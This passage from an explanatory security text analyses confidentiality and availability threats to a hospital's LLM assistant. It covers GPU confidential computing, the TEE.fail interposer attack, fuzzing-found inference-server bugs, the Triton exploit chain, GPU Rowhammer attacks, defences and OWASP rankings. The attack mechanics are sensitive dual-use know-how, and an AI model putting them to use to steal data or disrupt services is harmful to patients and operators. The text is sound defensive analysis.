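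The operator can also slow a service without stopping it. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested confidential computing on the B300, a Blackwell GPU. Two GPUs in a confidential virtual machine exchanged 510 gigabytes a second over NVLink. With NVLink disabled, the software fell back to a network connection that carried about 10 megabytes a second, some 50,000 times less. An operator who disabled NVLink would learn nothing about any patient, but would make a model spread over several GPUs too slow to use.

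Such a failure can happen without an attacker. Yin and Wang could not finish their test with eight GPUs because the host's software kept outdated information about the links. Encrypting the virtual machine could not prevent this, because the customer doesn't control the host's software.

### Can contracts or a second provider supply availability?

The hospital can improve availability without a guarantee from the chip by signing a contract, reserving machines or using a second provider. Each of these helps against different causes of downtime.

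A contract gives the provider a financial reason to keep the service running and to repair it quickly. It works well against carelessness and the temptation to sell the same capacity twice. It doesn't deter an intruder, who isn't a party to it. Compensation also comes too late to help a doctor who needed to check a drug at the bedside.

Reserved machines keep other tenants from competing for the hardware, but the provider still controls the power and the network. The hospital could instead install the GPUs in its own building. It would then be the operator, and no outside company could switch the machines off. But it would need its own spare parts, backup power and technicians, and a hostile employee could switch the machines off, as the provider's administrator could before.

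A second provider is the best answer to a single hostile operator, because she can't switch off machines that she doesn't run. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025%

of the time, which is about 13 minutes a year.

Attackers can stop both copies of the assistant at once if both providers run the same server software or depend on the hospital's single login service. If failures in shared parts like these stopped both copies 0.1% of the time, the assistant would be down for nearly nine hours a year. The hospital would then gain more from fixing the shared parts than from adding a third provider.

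Confidential computing makes a second provider easier to accept, because the hospital doesn't have to trust another company's administrators with readable patient records. But it can also make switching slower. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a confidential GPU with the standard loader. Their own loader, designed for confidential mode, took 8.4 seconds at best. If loading time is proportional to size, the hospital's 140 gigabytes of weights would take more than ten minutes with the standard loader and about 19 seconds with theirs, although loading four GPUs in parallel could shorten both times. A hospital that can't wait ten minutes should keep the second copy loaded.

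The new machine must also pass attestation, which normally requires NVIDIA's online services for revocation checks and reference values. If those services are unreachable, the hospital has to wait or send data to a machine it hasn't checked. It should decide which it will do before an outage happens, since an attacker might cause one hoping that tired engineers will skip the check.

The objection is therefore right about the service as a whole. A hospital can have both secrecy and good availability, but it has to get the availability by adding a second operator or running the machines itself, because any one operator can still stop its own machines. If the hospital uses only one provider, the analyst should list that provider as trusted for availability, as NVIDIA's own trust model does, even if she trusts it with nothing else.

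### What changed between Hopper and Blackwell

The hospital's main model needs four GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond one. The first software for Hopper supported only a single confidential GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic over PCIe but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed.

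Blackwell adds NVLink encryption, and NVIDIA supports it across up to eight GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a B300 server can be divided into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Behind a firewall, not encrypted | Probably the same, though sources disagree |
| PCIe | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers |
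| NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Smallest confidential unit with several GPUs | All eight GPUs in a server | Two GPUs |
| Switches between GPUs | Covered by attestation | Run by host software that attestation doesn't cover |

On Hopper, the hospital would have to rent the whole server, and someone with equipment on the NVLink connections could read what passed between the GPUs. On Blackwell, it could rent four GPUs and have that traffic encrypted, but it couldn't verify the host software that connects them. According to Yin and Wang, a customer can check the GPUs and see whether the links are healthy, but can't see which program set up the switches or where the switches send traffic. Encryption should make misdirected traffic unreadable, but the host can still misdirect it, which is another way to deny service.

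The sources disagree about whether HBM is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data and weights as encrypted in GPU memory. Yin and Wang state that a firewall protects HBM but nothing encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and say they did not audit security, so their description carries less weight here. Gu and colleagues also explain that data must be readable in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process it. Hopper's design relies on firewalls that block access from the host over PCIe and from other GPUs over NVLink.

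The evidence that Blackwell leaves HBM unencrypted is indirect. Yin and Wang measured arithmetic at 99.8% of normal speed and a memory test at 91%. These results are consistent with unencrypted HBM but don't prove it, because dedicated circuits can encrypt data quickly. The hospital should assume that HBM is unencrypted on both generations and that the data in it stays secret only if nobody opens the package.

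Both generations may later drop the staging buffer. NVIDIA's white paper on them covers both staging buffers and direct access over a PCIe link with built-in encryption. Gu and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's drivers still supported only staging buffers, although Linux gained initial support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026.

### How much the protection slows a model

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare the same hardware with confidential mode on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a single Hopper GPU in Google's cloud. The other two, by Yin and Wang and by Asad and Grunseid, tested Blackwell GPUs. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second each system produced in confidential mode.

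| Benchmark | Hardware | Model and load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests a second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once | 21.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | The same, with one setting changed | 9.2% |
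| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, standard software | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | About 3% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith report 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide the difference by the lower, confidential figure. The table instead divides by the normal figure, as the other two benchmarks do.

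The losses range from about 1% to 39% mainly because of software. GPU arithmetic runs at almost full speed, but every exchange between the processor and the GPU takes longer. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to a B200 took about 12 microseconds more in confidential mode, so that

added time per token step ≈ commands per step × 12 microseconds.

In one test, the inference server vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, and a step normally took 4.5 milliseconds. The formula predicts an extra delay of 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured delay was 2.28. Software that bundles many commands into one avoids most of this delay.

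Copies cause delays too. Inference servers often copy finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for each copy to finish, so the two no longer overlap. Yin and Wang recovered over half of the lost performance by turning off the scheduling feature that attempts this overlap. With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds a slowdown that such changes can't remove. The size of the loss depends on the workload. With eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its performance when answers were only 256 tokens long.

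NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal inference performance. The better results support that figure for well-tuned systems, but a hospital that installs standard software could lose far more performance. Yin and Wang, like Asad and Grunseid, also work for companies that sell confidential computing, and many of their figures come from single runs. Mozilla's Anonym ran the Hopper benchmark with Secure Boot off, so it did not measure a fully secured configuration. Chrapek and colleagues reported losses of only 4–8% on the same type of GPU.

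A loss of capacity matters most when the service is busy. Wang, Waqas and Smith kept 32 requests for Qwen3-30B-A3B running at once and measured a median wait for the first token of 2.9 seconds normally and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode. They treat this as an anomaly, because the confidential system had already reached its limit while the other had not. A hospital should still plan for it, since an attacker would choose a time when the confidential system is at its limit.

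For the simplified server that answers one request at a time, losing 15% of its capacity to confidential mode would raise the load from 70% to 82% and the average wait from seven seconds to about 16. If it lost 39%, the server couldn't keep up even without an attacker.

Confidential mode slows services more when they keep switching models, because the weights have to cross the encrypted link each time. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one H100 switching between three models answered 70% of requests within 40 seconds normally, but only 50% in confidential mode. The hospital should keep its main model loaded and give the small embedding model its own share of memory.

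### TEE.fail and the wires to memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the secrecy that confidential computing promises. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device called an interposer between the processor and its DDR5 host memory to record everything that passes between them. The researchers built the interposer from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

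The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel and AMD use encryption that always turns the same value at the same address into the same encrypted bytes. An observer who can't read a value can still tell when it repeats at that address. The accelerator design by Hua and colleagues avoids this by including in the encryption a version number that changes with every write. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops software on the host from reading the encrypted bytes, but the interposer captures them directly from the wires.

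The researchers extracted secret keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports on fully updated machines that counted as trustworthy. An attacker with such a signing key could run the hospital's assistant on an unprotected machine and sign a false report that it was inside a TEE. The hospital's software would accept the report and send the weights and patient records, which the attacker could read.

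The same keys let the researchers undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode and run AI workloads without TEE protection. They didn't have to break into the GPU. A GPU can prove that it is genuine, but the hospital also needs proof that the virtual machine using it is protected, and that proof comes from the processor.

The attack makes host memory less safe than HBM, even though host memory is encrypted and HBM probably isn't. Host memory's wires are exposed on a circuit board, whereas HBM's are inside the GPU's package, and an attacker trying to reach them might destroy the chip before she could read anything.

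SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to release a mitigation. Both companies treat physical attacks of this kind as outside their threat models. That is reasonable for customers worried about remote intruders, who can't attach a device to a memory module even with a stolen administrator's password, but much less so for those who bought confidential computing because they don't trust the provider, whose staff can open the machine.

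Other attacks on TEEs need only software. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, and a hostile host can exploit some of these flaws without special equipment. Manufacturers can often fix them with updates, and attestation reports show which firmware version a machine is running. The hospital should therefore reject machines with old firmware, although this wouldn't have stopped *TEE.fail*.

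For a confidential machine, the analyst should split the operator in her table into two attackers. The first has an administrator's account but can't touch the hardware, and the hospital can reasonably rely on an updated TEE to keep its data secret from this attacker. The second can open the server, so the hospital depends on locks, cameras and the provider's honesty. The hospital should ask who may enter the server room alone, and whether the provider would notice if someone took a machine offline for an hour and put it back.

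## When does one weakness, or one defence, affect both goals?

An intruder with full access to a server can copy its secrets or shut it down. Some faults in software and memory chips also let attackers with much less access, including ordinary customers, steal data or cause an outage. A defence that protects patient records may also help keep the assistant running, or it may make outages more likely.

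### Faults that appear when requests overlap

An inference server handles many requests at once and reuses stored results between them, so a mistake in how it tracks requests and results can harm users who did nothing unusual. Tests that send one request at a time miss such mistakes. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that looks for these mistakes in the open-source inference servers vLLM and SGLang.

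The attacker in their threat model has only query access. She sends valid requests through the documented interface and can choose when to send or cancel them. She can't pick a particular victim, see the server's internal state or run programs on the machine.

Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of automatically varied inputs. GRIEF varies whole sequences of requests:

1. It builds a timed sequence of requests, cancellations and disconnections.
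2. It runs the sequence on a live server and records delays, answers and memory use.
3. It changes the timing, adds or removes events, or joins parts of two sequences, and continues with the variants that put the server under pressure or make it behave oddly.
4. If something looks wrong, it repeats the sequence under controlled conditions. Where an answer has changed, it checks how probable the original word was. A model can waver between two almost equally likely words without any fault, so GRIEF counts the change as a bug only if the gap in probability is large.

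The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each server. In May they reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. The servers' developers had confirmed ten of these, and two had CVE numbers. Their table of results lists only 13: seven that corrupt or mix up stored data, four that delay other users, and two that crash or hang the server. In July, Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, reported 16, with ten confirmed and four CVE numbers. Ten confirmed bugs is the safest figure to use, because all three counts agree on it.

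In the corruption bug that the researchers studied most closely, the attacker's request made the server reuse stale parts of the KV cache for another user's request, and that user received a fluent but wrong answer. In one school maths problem, the model gave the correct answer, 87, when it ran alone. Under attack, it answered 63 in all ten trials because it left one number out of the final sum. At the hospital, a similar error might drop a drug from a patient's list without any warning.

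The evidence that the bug also reveals secrets is weaker. Zhao and colleagues describe one kind of wrong answer as a value copied from another request, which would be a leak. But when they tried three unrelated attack prompts, the victim's wrong answer stayed exactly the same, so it can't have depended on the attacker's text. They conclude that the bug doesn't behave like direct text leakage. Brachfeld writes that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. That may refer to a different bug, but the paper's detailed experiments don't demonstrate such a leak. The analyst should record a demonstrated threat to integrity and a possible threat to confidentiality.

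Another bug, in vLLM, let a single client stall all the others. Eight ordinary clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for a first token. An attacker then sent valid requests, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During the attack, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error, and the delays disappeared when the attacker stopped.

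Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold increase in waiting time, although their medians imply about 1,550-fold. Both ratios are so large partly because the test ran a tiny model on a fast GPU, so the normal wait was very short. For a hospital, the requests that received no answer matter more.

Batching gives little protection against this attack. Wang, Fan and colleagues measured small delays under batching, but that result depends on the server's main program being able to keep scheduling work. The attacker's requests created extra work for the host processor, and the operating system repeatedly paused the main program. The GPU then sat idle between steps, which delayed all users.

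GRIEF also found a way to crash SGLang after about two minutes of testing. The server was using adapters, small sets of extra weights that tailor one model to different tasks. When requests for several adapters arrived together and memory was nearly full, the scheduler lost track of which adapters were loaded, and the server process stopped. Each request was valid on its own, and the logs looked mostly normal until the crash. A hospital that serves one model without adapters isn't exposed to this bug, but it would be if each department had its own adapter.

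### What an open monitoring page gives away

Operators can also expose a server through its monitoring tools. DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program, publishes the temperature, load, memory use and errors of a server's GPUs for monitoring software. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose exporters anyone on the internet could read. In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava counted more than 12,000 GPUs and found exposed exporters at nearly 300 organisations.

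Anyone could read this data without exploiting a software flaw, because the exporters were reachable from the internet and required no password. It showed the exact GPU model, how busy the GPU was and whether it had errors. Someone planning to overload the hospital's assistant could use the load figures to choose a busy hour. Wang, Fan and colleagues found that their attack on GPU memory cost 40% less at busy times.

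The flaw, CVE-2026-47483, concerns extra pages that developers use to study how the exporter runs. About a quarter of the exposed servers offered these pages. Requests to some of these pages stay open for as long as the caller chooses, so many requests at once can use up the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official package, so operators' mistakes alone can't explain it.

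If the exporter crashes, monitoring stops but the model keeps running, though the extra load may slow a model on the same machine. The crash could still help a thief, because engineers who can't see load or error counts may miss other attacks. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) rates the flaw's effect on availability as high and on confidentiality as low. Those ratings don't cover everything a stranger can learn from an open exporter. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no exploitation on 28 July, the day NVIDIA published its bulletin.

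The two problems need separate remedies. Version 4.8.2 or later fixes the flaw, and the developers' pages are now off by default. But an updated exporter will still show GPU data to anyone who can reach it, so the operator also has to restrict it to a private network.

AMD has disclosed that a related problem in its own monitoring tool could let a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration without a password. The problem affected only one type of installation, and AMD considers the practical risk much lower in data centres with strict firewalls. The hospital's analyst should add monitoring tools to her diagram, because they can be useful to an attacker even if they have no patient data and no account on the assistant.

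### From an error message to control of a server

A disclosure that looks trivial can be the first step of a much more serious attack. Triton is NVIDIA's open-source inference server. Jackson (2025), in *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*, describes how researchers at the security company Wiz combined three flaws in it:

1. A specially crafted request caused an error message that contained the name of a private area of memory, through which parts of Triton exchange messages.
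2. Triton lets customers name a shared memory area so that they can pass data to a model faster. It did not check whether the area belonged to the customer, so an attacker could give the private name and read or write there.
3. By putting false internal messages in that area, she could take control of the server.

The name contains no patient data or model weights, so an analyst who saw only the error message would probably give the error a low priority. But an attacker who controls the server can steal its models, read the data it handles, change its answers or shut it down. Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07.

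Triton could have stopped this attack at the second step by checking who owned the memory area, even after the name had leaked. The hospital's engineers should assume that attackers will learn internal names, and check permission each time a program uses one. They should also record what an attacker could do next with each piece of information the server reveals.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

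Attackers can also reach both goals through Rowhammer, which involves reading memory rows repeatedly until the rows beside them lose enough electrical charge for bits to flip. The chip restores all charges many times a second, and modern chips give extra protection to the neighbours of heavily used rows. Attackers get round this protection by also reading decoy rows, which fill the short list of rows that the chip tracks.

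*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes an attack that flips bits in the memory of an RTX A6000 GPU. The researchers found eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested. One flipped bit was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points.

The damaging flips hit a weight's exponent, which has five bits in a 16-bit weight. Changing its highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by

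2¹⁶ = 65,536.

A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and far outweighs the other numbers in the calculation. Response times stay normal even though nearly every answer is wrong.

A flip in a page table can expose secrets instead. A page table is a list in GPU memory that links the addresses a program uses to physical locations, so it determines which memory the program can reach. The attacker gets one of her own page tables placed where a bit is likely to flip. If the flip redirects an entry to another of her page tables, she can edit that table to give herself access to any part of the GPU's memory.

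In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this method for both theft and sabotage. They read secret encryption keys and a language model's weights from GPU memory. They also changed one instruction in a mathematics library that many models use, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Finally, they took control of the host computer.

The last step worked even with the IOMMU enabled. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device can reach, and NVIDIA cited this kind of protection in its reply to Eclypsium. But the GPU has to share some memory with its driver, the privileged program that manages the GPU, and the researchers corrupted data there that the driver trusted.

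In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards and found bit flips on nearly all the A6000s, so the first result was not due to one bad card. They found none on the newer Ada version of the A6000. With a flip in a page table, they could read and write all of the host's memory. Another attack, GeForge, gave attackers much the same access. Both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

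The table below includes GPUThor, a stronger attack from August 2026. Error correction here means extra bits that let the memory repair some flips.

| Attack | What the attacker gained | Error correction | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Ruined models | Off | No effect, since the attack stays in GPU memory |
| GDDRHammer | All GPU and host memory | Off | Off |
| GeForge | Control of the host | Off | Off |
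| GPUBreach | All GPU memory and control of the host | Off | On |
| GPUThor | Crashes and control of the host | On | Off for most of the usable errors, on for one |

In every case the attacker had to run her own program on the GPU, so a thief with only a nurse's password could not launch the attack. Another tenant could, or someone who had planted a malicious software library. The cards in these attacks all used GDDR6 memory. *GPUHammer* reported no flips on an A100 with HBM, the kind of memory in the hospital's GPUs. The hospital is more exposed if the provider runs the small embedding model, which searches the patient records, on a cheaper card with GDDR6.

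### What error correction prevents

On the A6000, one byte of error-correcting code protects every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look the same as a single flip, which leads the code to "repair" the wrong bit. The early attacks produced so few flips that two rarely fell close together, and NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence. But while preparing *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out GDDR6 cards with error correction switched off by default.

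According to Lin and colleagues, error correction takes up 6.25% of the A6000's memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes, and can slow a model by up to 10%. If every answer took 10% longer on the simplified server that handles one request at a time, the load would rise from 70% to 77% and the average wait from seven seconds to about 11. A server with spare capacity can handle this slowdown, but a full server would need more hardware.

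*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) weakened the case for relying on error correction alone. Its attack read the rows next to the target more often than the decoy rows. With error correction off, it produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card. On the A6000, taking over the host took 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method.

With error correction on, the A6000 suffered about one double flip an hour. It could detect these errors but not repair them, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The researchers observed 23.5 such errors in a day of attack on one section of memory. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, the card is out of service for

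0.3 / (24 / 23.5 + 0.3) ≈ 22.7%

of the time, or about five and a half hours a day. After the ninth error, which came within 18 hours, the card also marked itself as needing replacement. Error correction therefore blocked many attempts to misuse flipped bits, but it gave the same attacker a reliable way to stop the service.

It did not block all of them. After a double flip, programs could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped. Of 94 such errors, 26 could be used to take over the host if the IOMMU was off. The researchers also found one triple flip that the card repaired wrongly without stopping, and this allowed a takeover with the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips in advance took about four days.

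The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on all four types of card with error correction enabled. The paper describes this result only for the A6000, because the researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable error correction. A hospital that rents such a card may also be unable to use this defence, which NVIDIA recommends.

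The Next Web reports that NVIDIA now advises operators to combine error correction with the IOMMU, watch the error counts and restrict untrusted programs. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack before it succeeds. But the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an attacker who crashes the monitoring exporter could hide the rise.

### Which defences help against both goals?

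The table sorts the main defences by their effect on each goal.

| Defence | Information disclosure | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing request options that nobody needs | Makes the model harder to copy | Removes some ways to stall the server |
| Query limits | Slow down copying of the model | Slow down overload |
| Hardware without other tenants | Stops leaks to neighbours | Stops neighbours from slowing or crashing the GPU |
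| Error correction in memory | Stops most known Rowhammer theft | Prevents ruined models, but costs speed and allows forced resets |
| Separate caches | Stop users from timing each other's prompts | Reduce capacity |
| Replicas | Add copies that someone can steal | Keep the service running if one copy fails |
| Blocking requests when a security check fails | Keeps data protected | Turns the failed check into an outage |

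**Refusing unnecessary options** takes little effort and is often overlooked. The attack by Carlini and colleagues on the final layer of a model relied on optional settings that returned probabilities and changed the scores of chosen tokens. The vLLM attack that stalled eight clients relied on a particular combination of documented settings. A doctor needs none of these, so the hospital's application can set every option itself and pass on only the text of the question. Someone with a nurse's password then can't use either attack through the normal page. An intruder who reaches the inference server directly still can, so the server should accept requests only from the application.

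**Query limits** help against both goals, but the hospital needs a different limit for each. A daily limit slows down copying the model, which takes many answers. At 200 questions a day, an attacker with one stolen login would need 2,000 days to collect 400,000 answers, roughly the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi. The same limit would not prevent an attacker from overloading the service, because 17 very long requests at once are more than the hospital's four GPUs can hold. The hospital therefore also has to limit how much memory each user can occupy at a time.

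Neither limit would reliably stop the vLLM attack, because the attacker never had more than one request running. The operator has to fix the bug or refuse the settings that trigger it. Monitoring each user's waiting time would at least reveal the problem, which did not appear in the server's error log.

**Hardware without other tenants** removes several threats at once, because there is no neighbour to read leftover memory, measure shared links, compete for GPU time or flip bits. The hospital pays more for this, since it has to rent capacity it may not always use. It also doesn't protect against the hospital's own software. In *GPUBreach*, a program with ordinary permissions could take over a machine that had only one customer, so the hospital still needs to control which programs run on its GPUs.

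### Which defences help one goal at the expense of the other?

Separate caches stop one user from testing guesses about another's prompts by timing responses, but the server then has to store duplicate keys and values for text that users share, or recompute them. If the hospital's standing instructions are 2,000 tokens long, their keys and values take up about 0.66 gigabytes. One shared copy is negligible, but separate copies for 100 active users would take up 66 gigabytes, over a third of the memory available for caches. If the server deleted the copies to save space, rebuilding each one would take all four GPUs almost 0.2 seconds.

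The hospital could avoid most of this slowdown because the instructions are the same for everyone and reveal nothing about a patient. It could share the cache for the instructions and separate everything after them, for example by putting each user's secret random value between the instructions and the patient's data. A clerk who timed her requests could then learn at most that somebody had used the assistant recently. The remaining slowdown depends on how often different users send the same text, such as a treatment guideline, and the engineers should measure that on the hospital's own traffic.

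Separate caches still depend on the server's code to keep them apart, and GRIEF found bugs in that kind of code. Two independent servers, for example one for psychiatry and one for everyone else, would give stronger protection, but each would need its own 140-gigabyte copy of the weights. On the hospital's four GPUs, two copies would leave 40 gigabytes for caches, enough for 12 prompts of 10,000 tokens instead of 54. The hospital would have to double its hardware to avoid this loss, so it should reserve this option for records that need unusual protection.

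Replicas are complete copies of the service, and they have the opposite effect. Like the second provider, a second copy that fails independently would reduce downtime from about 44 hours a year to 13 minutes. But suppose each copy also adds an independent chance *q* that someone steals its secrets in a given year. With *n* copies,

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

If *q* is 1%, for illustration, a second copy raises the chance of theft from 1% to 1.99%. A third copy raises it to 2.97% and can save at most those 13 minutes. Failures are never fully independent, but on this calculation the hospital has good reason to stop at two copies unless it has evidence that two often fail together.

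The hospital can also make the spare server less valuable to a thief by running the original public model on it, without the hospital's extra training, and using it only during an outage. The answers might be worse, but a thief could not steal the trained weights from the spare server or extract clinical notes from them. Patient data would still pass through the spare server during an outage, so it needs the same access controls as the main server.

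If the spare has to hold the trained weights, the hospital can keep them encrypted until it needs them, but then the spare can't start without the key. If the key is stored in only one place, the same outage may make it unreachable. Storing copies in several places reduces that risk but gives a thief more chances to find one. The hospital should test whether the spare can get its key when the main site is down.

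### What should happen when a security check fails?

Any security check can fail. A fail-closed system blocks requests when a check is unavailable, while a fail-open system lets them through unchecked. Suppose the filter that blocks answers repeating long passages from the hospital's clinical notes is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. During those hours, doctors can't use the assistant if the system is fail-closed. If it is fail-open, they get answers the filter hasn't checked.

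An attacker doesn't have to wait for the nine unchecked hours. If she can crash the filter with a flood of requests, she can choose when to do it and then ask for the notes. A fail-open design therefore lets her steal data by attacking the filter's availability. With a fail-closed design, she gets no notes, but she can stop the whole assistant by crashing this one small program.

The A6000 has both problems. It stops when it detects a double bit flip, so an attacker can force a reset about once an hour. But stopping takes 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for the attacker to use the corrupted data. Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine the failure to the program that triggered it, so other users can keep working. Their error correction is only as strong as the A6000's, so a triple flip could still go unnoticed if an attacker managed to cause one.

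The hospital can apply the same idea to its own checks by blocking only what the failed check protected. If the filter for clinical notes is down, the application could switch to the public model, which cannot repeat the notes because it was never trained on them. If the login service is down, the gateway could refuse new logins but let doctors who have already signed in continue until the end of their shift. A thief who is already signed in would also keep access, so the hospital should still be able to end a single session by hand.

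When some checks fail, the application can't safely offer even a reduced service. If it can't confirm which patients' records a doctor may see, it should not search the record database for her, even in an emergency. She needs another way to get the information, such as asking a pharmacist or using a read-only copy of the record on the ward. The hospital should choose and rehearse its response to each failed check in advance, because staff under pressure will be tempted to switch the check off.

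## How does an analyst decide which goal matters more for a given system?

A filter that blocks every answer when it fails protects patients' notes but causes more outages. The hospital can't judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile until it knows whether a leak or an outage would harm it more. Its analyst can consult records of past incidents, severity scores and estimates of future losses, but needs to adjust all three for the hospital's circumstances.

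### OWASP's votes and incidents

OWASP ranked earlier editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications by practitioners' votes alone. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The security company ReversingLabs (2026) reports that the project built classifiers to sort these records but excluded about 14% for lack of detail, leaving 6,639.

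The vote made up 75% of the final ranking and the incidents 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project's leaders, who did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI systems, traces the categories through all three editions:

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6th | 2nd | 2nd |
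| Model Denial of Service, later Unbounded Consumption | 4th | 10th | 6th |
| Model Theft | 10th | Part of Unbounded Consumption | Part of Unbounded Consumption |

OWASP ranked denial of service above disclosure in 2023 and eight places below it in the next edition. It also widened the denial-of-service category in that edition to include costs and copied models, so the drop doesn't only reflect a changed view of outages. Still, an analyst who copied the 2023 ranking into her threat model would have had to reverse it two years later, even if her own system hadn't changed.

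The 2026 positions rest on different kinds of evidence. Practitioners' views on disclosure closely matched the incident data, and according to Respan, OWASP expresses the most confidence there. Help Net Security attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to practitioners giving more weight to exhausted resources and budgets. The rise therefore shows greater concern among practitioners, but not necessarily more frequent attacks.

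The final order may also owe more to judgement than the 75% suggests. Prompt injection won the vote, but on incident counts alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. If OWASP had simply averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5,

while disclosure, at about second place on both measures, would have scored about 2 and come first. OWASP may have averaged vote totals instead of ranks, which would favour a clear winner, or the project's leaders may have adjusted the result.

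The leaders attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to block it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but it would also explain any other risk with few recorded incidents. Testing it would require a count of blocked attempts, which vulnerability databases don't collect. Some injection attacks may also be missing from the count because the classifiers labeled them by their result. If a planted sentence causes a system to leak a patient's record, a classifier could reasonably label the incident as disclosure.

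DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes OWASP's own diagram as a target with three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system, namely prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains four weaknesses that carry an attack further, including excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs. The centre contains the final harms, which are leaked data, excessive consumption and misinformation. An analyst comparing disclosure with denial of service should compare the entries in the centre with each other.

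### Which incidents reach a database

OWASP's announcement (2026) refers to thousands of real incidents, and Invicti gives the totals, but neither breaks them down by category. The hospital can't tell from a rank whether leaks were twice or twenty times as common as outages. A count for each category wouldn't be conclusive either, because it would depend heavily on what the collectors accepted as an incident.

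*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public dataset, shows how broad that definition can be. It includes real break-ins, but also published software flaws, attacks that researchers demonstrated, findings from security tests, and one entry for each test in a popular vulnerability scanner. These entries are useful for learning what attackers could do. But if an analyst used them to estimate how often attacks happen, she would partly be measuring how many tests the scanner's developers had written.

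The two goals also leave different traces. Users notice an outage within minutes, but the operator may describe it only as "degraded performance" on a status page. If the attacker sent only valid requests, there may be no software flaw to enter in a vulnerability database. Cost exhaustion may appear only on a bill that the operator never publishes.

Laws often require companies to report leaks of personal data, which puts more of these leaks on record. But a company can only report a leak it has found, and someone who reads prompts from memory or slowly copies a model may leave no trace. Respan notes that OWASP's definition of disclosure now covers channels such as response times and the length of answers. Few operators would notice a leak of that kind.

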